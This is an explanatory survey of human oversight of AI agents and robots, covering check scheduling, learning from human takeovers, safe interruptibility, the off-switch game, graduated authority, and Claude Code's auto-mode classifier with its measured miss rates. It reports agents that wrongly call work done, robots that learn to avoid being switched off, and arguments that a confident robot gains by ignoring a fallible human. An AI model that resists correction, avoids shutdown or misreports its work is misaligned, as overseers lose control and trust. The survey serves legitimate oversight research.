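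The assumption that one mistake spoils everything after it is too pessimistic for some tasks. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of four language-model agents writing reports, with automated checks on the numbers. Without checks, only 60.7 percent of false statements survived to the final report. The share was 58.4 percent with a check at the end and 16.2 percent with a check at every handoff. These results support early checks less strongly than they appear to, because the end check could only detect errors, with no agent left to fix them. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, a mistake found at the end still leads to a correction.

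If later steps don't depend on the mistake, the person can fix the one wrong item, and the later steps don't have to be redone. Two participants in the eight-person study did this by downloading the spreadsheet and editing it themselves. In such cases, checking at the end takes less work than the formula predicts.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Zhou and colleagues count only lost time as harm, and they acknowledge that a wrong flight booking or a deleted file costs more than the seconds it takes to repeat a step. Their formula is easy to extend. Return to the two-step task, and suppose that the second step sends an email to a customer. Let H be the harm, in the same units, each time the agent sends an email that is wrong, whether the mistake was in preparing it or in sending it. By another new calculation from the formula, the middle check pays when

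(1 − p) · H > p² + p − 1

At 90 percent success per step, the harm has to exceed about 7 units, and at 99 percent, about 97. If a unit is ten seconds, 97 units is about 16 minutes, and a bad email to a customer can easily do more harm than that. So even when an agent gets 99 steps in 100 right, the best schedule can change from one check at the end to one before the email goes out.

That check catches only mistakes in the first step. If the agent writes the right email and sends it to the wrong person, the user finds out afterwards under either schedule. Preventing that requires an approval gate before the send step. Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, has such a gate before irreversible actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a general rule that irreversible actions always need approval and reversible ones generally don't. By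 the calculation above, "always" is too strict for actions that can't do much harm, but people can apply the rule without knowing the agent's success rate.

When an action could do great harm, checking first may not be enough to justify it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can act on a stored piece of information, verify it first or not act at all. As the possible harm grows, the best choice moves from acting to verifying and then, if the check is imperfect, to not acting. Suppose the information is wrong 10 percent of the time and the check gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time. If the check finds no error, there is still a 1.2 percent chance that the information is wrong. If acting on wrong information is more than about 82 times as bad as not acting, the agent shouldn't act even when the check finds no error, so it has no reason to run the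 check.

### Reliable agents need fewer checks

The agents in these calculations are much worse than current ones. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which were 30 to 60 percent on several benchmarks. One of those benchmarks is OSWorld, in which agents carry out tasks on a real computer. Claude Opus 5 completes 83.4 percent of the OSWorld tasks, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026). In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent and the best agent at 90.2 percent.

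On a 16-step task, a success rate of 30 to 60 percent means the agent gets about 93 to 97 percent of individual steps right. A success rate of 86 percent means it gets about 99 percent of them right. Zhou and colleagues calculated when to check an agent on a 16-step image-editing task at different levels of per-step reliability. At 70 percent or below, their schedule has a check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent only the final check is left. So for reversible tasks of this length, a single review at the end, which their participants disliked, may now be the quickest arrangement.

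Zhao and colleagues calculate that the best interval between checks is roughly the square root of c/e steps, where a check uses c times the resources of a step and e is the share of steps the agent gets wrong. When a check uses the same resources as one step, their exact formula gives an interval of about three steps at an error rate of 10 percent, nine or ten at 1 percent and 31 at 0.1 percent. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore run about three times as long between checks.

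They tested the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got 4.9 percent of the steps wrong, and the rule called for a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this was the cheapest schedule that met the reliability target. One chain failed, and the cost was exactly what they had forecast.

Software did the checking in that experiment. It made no mistakes, and each check took the same time however many steps it covered. People take longer to check more steps. If checking ten steps takes ten times as long as checking one, waiting saves no time, and the best interval under the rule is a single step. Human checking time probably grows more slowly than that. In the 48-person experiment, the average confirmation took 38 percent less time with intermediate checks, because participants had fewer steps to consider. The square-root rule is therefore likely to give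 intervals that are somewhat too long for a human checker.

Intermediate checks also become worthwhile again when tasks are longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, Claude Fable 5.1 fully completes 41.7 percent of tasks, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. If such a task had 16 steps, that would mean about 95 percent success per step, and with the image-editing times the formula still favors intermediate checks. Redoing a task also takes longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on this benchmark, so a mistake in the first few minutes can waste most of that time.

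Mistakes can be hard to spot even when they are rare. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the top agents score 98 percent on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents lose points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually report the work as done anyway. A user who checks only at the end has to compare the numbers with the source, because the agent's report won't reveal the problem.

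Since reliability differs between agents and tasks, Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated success rate as the agent works. If the initial estimate counts as nine successes and one failure, the rate starts at 90 percent. After 40 more successes it is 98 percent, and the algorithm spaces the checks further apart. After a failure it moves them closer together. One participant described treating a new employee the same way, asking to see intermediate steps until the person had done the job correctly several times.

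### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of calculating when software should involve its user is much older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

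Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. Let B be the benefit of acting over not acting when the user wants the action, and L the loss from acting when they don't. The program should act if the probability that the user wants the action is above

p* = L / (L + B)

Someone deep in another task loses more from an unwanted calendar window, so L is higher and the threshold rises. If the user is in a hurry, the program's failure to help does more harm, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

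Asking gives the program a third option, so it has two thresholds instead of one. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but also less useful than doing what the user wants without asking. Suppose the values are as follows.

| | User wants the meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing when the probability is below 29 percent, ask when it is between 29 and 89 percent, and act when it is above 89 percent. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz found that people spend longer on them before they are ready to schedule anything.

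Horvitz's thresholds apply to a single decision. Zhou and colleagues' formula also accounts for the extra work of finding and fixing a mistake from step 2 when the check comes only after step 12. But the schedule in the 48-person experiment used one average success rate for every step of a task, while LookOut assessed each email individually. The uncertainty also differs. LookOut's was about what the user wanted, whereas a scheduled check is mainly meant to find out whether the agent did what the user had already asked for.

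Researchers have since applied Horvitz's approach to language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent weigh how much an answer is likely to improve the outcome against the burden of asking the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a wider framework and notes that a question has no informational value if no possible answer would change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are. The burden of a question also depends on what else is waiting for the user, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) extends the calculation to several tasks whose questions compete for one person's attention.

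## Robots that learn from human takeovers

A well-timed check saves the user time on one task, but the agent may make the same mistake on the next. Robot developers deal with this by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong, then training the control software on what the person did. Over time, the robot should need less correction.

### Why a robot drifts

The simplest way to teach a robot arm is to steer it through the task a few dozen times and train a neural network to copy the movements. This is called imitation learning, and the trained network, which chooses movements based on camera images and joint positions, is called a policy. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup to a shelf and drifts two centimeters to the left. The person never steered it there during the demonstrations, so the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong and may take the arm even further from the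 positions in the training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the policy chooses wrongly in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

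T² · ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figure would be 0.1.

The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks reach it. A policy with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could make all its errors on the first step, failing there 10 percent of the time. If it never recovers, each failure spoils all 100 steps, which gives an average of 10 spoiled steps per run. If every step instead has the same 0.001 chance of starting an unrecoverable failure, the average is about 4.9.

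The bound is much lower for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations that its own movements lead to:

u · T · ε

Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes every later step. A smaller u means that mistakes are easier to recover from.

| After one wrong step | u | Bound for T = 100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is back on course at once | 1 | 0.1 |
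| The expert needs a few steps to recover | 5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody can recover, because the cup is broken | 100 | 10 |

In the last row, training on the robot's own situations brings no improvement over plain imitation. The two bounds also use different error rates. A robot gets into a wider range of situations than an expert does, so reaching an error rate of 0.001 in the robot's situations may take more data.

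### DAgger and who starts the correction

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the data that the lower bound calls for.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
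4. The developers add the labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also control the robot part of the time, because an untrained policy gets into many situations that a better one will never reach. The number of rounds the guarantee requires is roughly proportional to u times T. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

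An expert who only labels can't rescue the run in progress, because corrections take effect only after the next round of training. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that labeling is also hard for people. A driver whose car doesn't respond to the wheel perceives this as steering lag, and probably gives worse labels as a result. In HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over whenever they judge it necessary, and the policy learns from what they do while in control. HG-DAgger outperformed DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

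This makes the correction an interruption, so somebody has to watch the robot the whole time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot instead asks for help when its situation is new or risky, and a budget limits how often it may ask. In *ARMADA* (2025), the robot detects its own failures, some of which are hard to recover from. For example, a robot that fails to hang up a mug may leave it on its side on the table, where even a person has trouble picking it up with the robot's hand. The system therefore rewinds to an earlier state before the person takes over. Without rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less.

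### HIL-SERL: from constant help to none

A robot that only copies its operator can hardly become better than the operator. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward for success and learns by trial and error which movements succeed, but this can take impractically long on a real arm. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines copying with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL.

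For each task, the operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier that recognizes from camera images when the task is done, and its output is the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Then the robot practices while the operator watches, using a 3D mouse to take over if the arm gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't get out of.

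The system keeps two stores of data. The operator's movements go into both, the robot's own movements go into only one, and each training batch draws half its examples from each store. A few seconds of human steering therefore influence training far more than a few seconds of the robot's practice. To learn to insert a memory card, the robot made 32,000 movements at ten per second, or about 53 minutes of motion in an hour and a half of training.

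For most tasks, the researchers also trained a policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and aiming for a similar number of takeovers per attempt. They then tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per run, HG-DAgger | Time per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
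| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

With a similar amount of human help, the policy that also learned from its own successes and failures was more reliable and faster. The difference in speed is to be expected, because that policy's reward is worth slightly less the later it finishes the task, while a policy that copies people also copies their hesitations.

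Luo and colleagues measured the takeover rate as the share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 attempts. At first the operator took over for long stretches. As the policy improved, short corrections were enough, and by the end of training the rate was zero. Under HG-DAgger, the rate did not decline steadily. The success rate during training is a poor guide to progress because it includes attempts that the operator rescued, so the 100 test runs are better evidence.

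The closest evidence on what happens when an operator stops helping too early comes from runs with no takeovers, in which the researchers provided 200 demonstrations instead. The robot then inserted the memory card only 48 percent of the time and never succeeded with the dashboard panel. It learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but takeovers are impractical for that task anyway. These runs show that the robot needs corrections to learn some tasks, but not when the operator could safely have stopped.

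Operators can also help too much. Luo and colleagues advise them not to keep steering the robot all the way to success, especially early on, because this makes the learner overestimate how good its situation is and can make training unstable. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

The perfect scores apply to a narrow range of starting positions. The memory card's position varied by 4 centimeters and 6 degrees, and the handover task had no variation. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested HIL-SERL on a simulated task, where it reached 94 percent success with a narrow range of starting positions but 2 percent with a broad one, even with takeovers. A takeover rate that has dropped to zero may therefore rise again when somebody moves the table.

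### π∗0.6: corrections and practice in rounds

HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) started from a large model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The model takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and produces movements for two arms. The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso on a professional machine.

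The training method, RECAP, works in rounds. The robot attempts the task many times, on its own or with an expert who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until success. If a movement improves this forecast by enough, the system labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". It always labels the expert's movements positive. The model trains on all the movements and their labels, so it can learn even from failed attempts. When the robot is deployed, the label is set to positive.

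| Task | Data per round (two rounds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no takeovers | Success above 90% after the first round; 50% more items per hour after the second |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with takeovers | Boxes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level |
| One T-shirt, collar must face up | 600 attempts, no takeovers | 97% success |

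After practicing on the robot, the model more than doubled its output per hour on espresso and on a more varied laundry task, and its failures fell by about half. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except the varied laundry. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the takeovers. Performance on two of the three tasks in the table improved without any. The third task, with the boxes, used both kinds of data, and no comparison run left the takeovers out. Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role. They say an expert can show the robot how to avoid or recover from a disaster, but a takeover disrupts the run and doesn't teach subtler things, such as speed, which the robot improves through practice.

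RECAP also takes longer than HIL-SERL to learn from a correction. HIL-SERL sends updated policies to the robot while it practices, so a correction can change the robot's behavior within the same session. RECAP updates the model only between rounds, so hundreds of attempts may pass before a correction takes effect. Amin and colleagues chose this schedule for convenience and suggest continuous updates as future work.

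### How good are the corrections?

Labeling every human movement as positive makes sense if experts always correct well, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. Eight people with experience of steering robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and tended to take over when it stopped making progress. The researchers used a reference estimate of movement quality to compare the person's movement with the one the robot would have made. The person's was better in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. Physical Intelligence's experts may well do better on a real robot they know, but a method that treats every correction as right probably still teaches the robot some bad movements.

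One remedy is to trust people only where they are consistent. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, looked at demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative knot. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely at the moments that required precision. The method therefore limits how far the policy's movement π(s) in situation s may be from the average human movement β(s):

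|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κ · σ(s)

Here σ(s) is the spread of the human movements and κ is a constant. The robot has to stay close to the human movements where people agree, but can rely on its own experience where they don't. It reached 90 percent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

Ankile and colleagues developed Mulligan, a method for choosing where operators spend their effort. In one case, a policy succeeded 86 percent of the time, and 95 percent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so an operator who sets up objects at random mostly watches the robot do what it already can. Mulligan starts part of each round from positions where the robot has just failed and spreads the rest over untried ones. If the robot drops an object, the operator picks it up, then resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task without dropping anything, because the rescue alone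 teaches the robot only how to pick things up again. Combined with a network that rates the policy's candidate movements, Mulligan achieved a final success rate 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's in three real tasks and 2,550 test runs. While the robots were still learning, robot and operator together completed 98 percent of the supervised runs.

Software can also do some of the correcting. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a second model to notice when the robot has stopped making progress and to bring it back to a promising position, using a memory of past interventions. This reduced human interventions by 57 percent and raised average success by 8.6 percent compared with earlier methods. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the second model alongside the robot's policy and keeps the human override as a safety layer. These systems change what the takeover rate means,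 because it now also falls when the second model rescues the robot. A related approach for web agents predicts when the user will take over.

### Learning to avoid the off switch

A robot that learns from experience can also learn from being stopped by people. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, although its owner still prefers it to carry them and only wanted to keep it dry.

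They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward r plus the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)

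Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action the agent really takes)

Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning uses that value even on days when someone shuts the robot down, so going out keeps its full value. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns, so it values going out at only 0.5 (ignoring the discount). Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, but a simple change fixes this by making it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

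The proof requires a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions can't succeed every time at first, because the agent would never learn what happens without them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let an interruption fail with some probability that shrinks toward zero, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. HIL-SERL's learning rule resembles Q-learning in that it estimates the value of the next situation using the policy's own next movement, not the operator's. That should reduce the bias, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

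Safe interruptibility also rules out the opposite problem, an agent that seeks interruptions. A learner could start seeking them if it counted the operator's successes as its own, because getting into trouble would then look like a good way to finish the task.

### Reasons to accept correction

Orseau and Armstrong's agent learns to disregard interruptions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose an agent that treats them as evidence. Their robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad, and stopping a bad plan serves the robot's goal.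 Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

A new numerical example shows the argument and its weak point. Suppose the plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
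| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

With these symmetrical stakes, a robot that leans toward acting should wait for a person only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At 60 percent confidence, it does better to wait even for a fallible person, but at 95 percent it does better to ignore one who is wrong one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

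This is a problem for a robot that learns from people, because each correction reduces its uncertainty about what they want, and so reduces its reason to accept the next correction. That is fine if the robot has learned the right thing, but if it has become confident and wrong, it will disregard a person when the correction matters most. The argument also depends on the robot's goal being the person's benefit, which training may not achieve.

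*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the robot has new incentives to disable the switch when the human and the robot do not both see the whole situation. People who supervise agents usually see only part of what the agent has read and done.

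### Authority that grows skill by skill

These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do. A company that uses agents can also restrict what they are allowed to do, and lift the restrictions as the agents prove reliable. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose this for language-model agents that do professional work. An agent has a separate level of authority for each skill:

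- At the entry level, it only observes how a professional works.
- In the sandbox, it writes drafts, and the person reviews all of them.
- At the draft level, its work is headed for real use, but the person approves each piece before it has any outside effect.
- At the autonomous level, it works by itself under automatic monitoring, and the person steps in only for exceptions.

An agent can move up from the sandbox or draft level only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three evaluation periods earlier and its current correction rate is below a set limit. If the company has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the agent's work must also pass. A person must then authorize the promotion. The system lowers the agent's level without asking anyone if the correction rate rises too high or the requests become too unfamiliar.

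Suppose each period covers 50 letters, the limit is 10 percent, and a person corrects 12, 9, 7 and 3 letters in four successive periods. The correction rate has fallen from 24 to 6 percent, so the person may promote the agent. If the rule is read literally, an agent that needed no corrections from the start would never qualify, because its rate can't fall.

The system also stores each correction as a pair, the rejected version and the better one. Language agents can lose track of a correction even within a single run, but this system looks up relevant pairs and shows them to the agent when it does similar work. Corrections applied this way can take effect within hours and are easy to undo. Once the company has enough pairs, it can use them to retrain the model, though Weber and Taneja don't say how many that takes.

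A low correction rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Luo and colleagues could tell the difference by testing their robots 100 times without an operator. Such a test is harder when the work is advice to a client. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how engaged reviewers are and running periodic seeded checks, such as drafts with known mistakes.

Most of this remains a proposal. A pilot tested part of ADAPT, the software meant to run the scheme, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote answers and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. The average was 0.717 when the system could only look up a professional's raw material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into guidance on the professional's method and style. The score fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and returned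 to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. These scores predate any human review and have no confidence intervals. The pilot did not test whether stored corrections prevent repeated mistakes or whether the rules promote and demote agents at the right time.

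## Permission prompts in coding agents, and their replacement by an automated checker

Anthropic suspected that many Claude Code users had stopped reading what they approved. Until August 2026, users by default had to approve most actions that edited files, ran shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or used the network. Anthropic now calls this Manual mode. Auto mode, in which a second AI model does most of the approving, has replaced it as the default.

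### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These figures don't prove that anyone was careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if those 97 were for harmless things such as running the tests.

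Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, and so do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. Without an automated checker, then, many users would still not have reviewed each action carefully.

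After enough permission prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48 percent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention was selective. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of the prompts.

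People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70 against 43 percent), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

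### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview for Team customers. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs with nobody present still started in Manual mode. Users can switch back at any time.

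In the current documentation, Anthropic describes a fixed order of steps:

1. Permission rules come first. A user or company can list actions that the agent may always take, may never take, or may take only with a person's approval. Auto mode suspends any "always allow" rule so broad that it would let nearly every command through.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder mostly go ahead without review.
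3. A classifier, which is a separate model, judges almost everything else before it happens. It considers whether the user authorized this particular action, and not just whether the action would help with the task.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on.

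Suppose a user types "cancel my job". The agent finds several jobs running on a shared group of computers, picks the one with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks this, because the user never named that job and it may belong to a colleague. The agent can then ask which job the user meant. In Manual mode, the user would have seen the deletion command and had to notice that its job number was wrong.

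The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence its decision. To save time, it first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, which clears most actions, and reasons at length only about the rest.

| Anthropic's test | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
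| Actions missed, out of 52 in which Claude had really overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |

At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, the classifier would review about 5,000 harmless actions before reaching twenty false blocks, so a return to manual approval usually has another cause. The agent may keep trying things the user hasn't authorized, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual cause.

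In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorization. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The test was small and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

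Users can still restrict the agent through the conversation. If they write "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks deployment until they lift the restriction. The classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

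Auto mode also gives users fewer chances to correct the agent, because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. Yet 57 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that misunderstands what its user wants can waste hours without doing anything the classifier would block.

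### Testing people against the checker

To find out whether users were approving prompts without reading them, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

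The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode stopped 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers recognized 15 percent of the commands that the checker caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. Their mistakes therefore overlapped, and keeping the prompts as a second check would have added almost nothing.

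Testers were also less likely to catch the dangerous command if it appeared later in a session. The detection rate fell from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them also gets through more prompts, which could explain part of the decline even if nobody's attention faded.

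The 13.6 percent figure may not reflect what people can do, because the testers were not working in their own codebases, had no files to lose and were paid to get through a coding task. Developers would probably be more careful on the job with a command that could delete a week of their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when users can leave its agents running for hours. But a modest bias would not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

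People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories.

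| | Approve every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People asked to approve each action blocked more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 prompts to answer, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so they had reason to keep reading. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

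The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so every one that went through had a person's approval. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier itself can refuse an action. Standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

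The two experiments are compatible. An automated checker very likely does better than a developer answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, but nobody has shown that it does better than a person who gets a few clearly worded requests a day.

### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 percent.

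These figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. If the safety system had flagged 400 manual sessions and 1,040 auto mode sessions, and each mode had produced the same number of seriously harmful sessions, say 25, the shares would still be about 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Users also chose their own mode, and people who work on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and may bias the comparison in the other direction. The comparison is mild evidence that auto mode doesn't increase serious harm, and weaker evidence that it reduces it.

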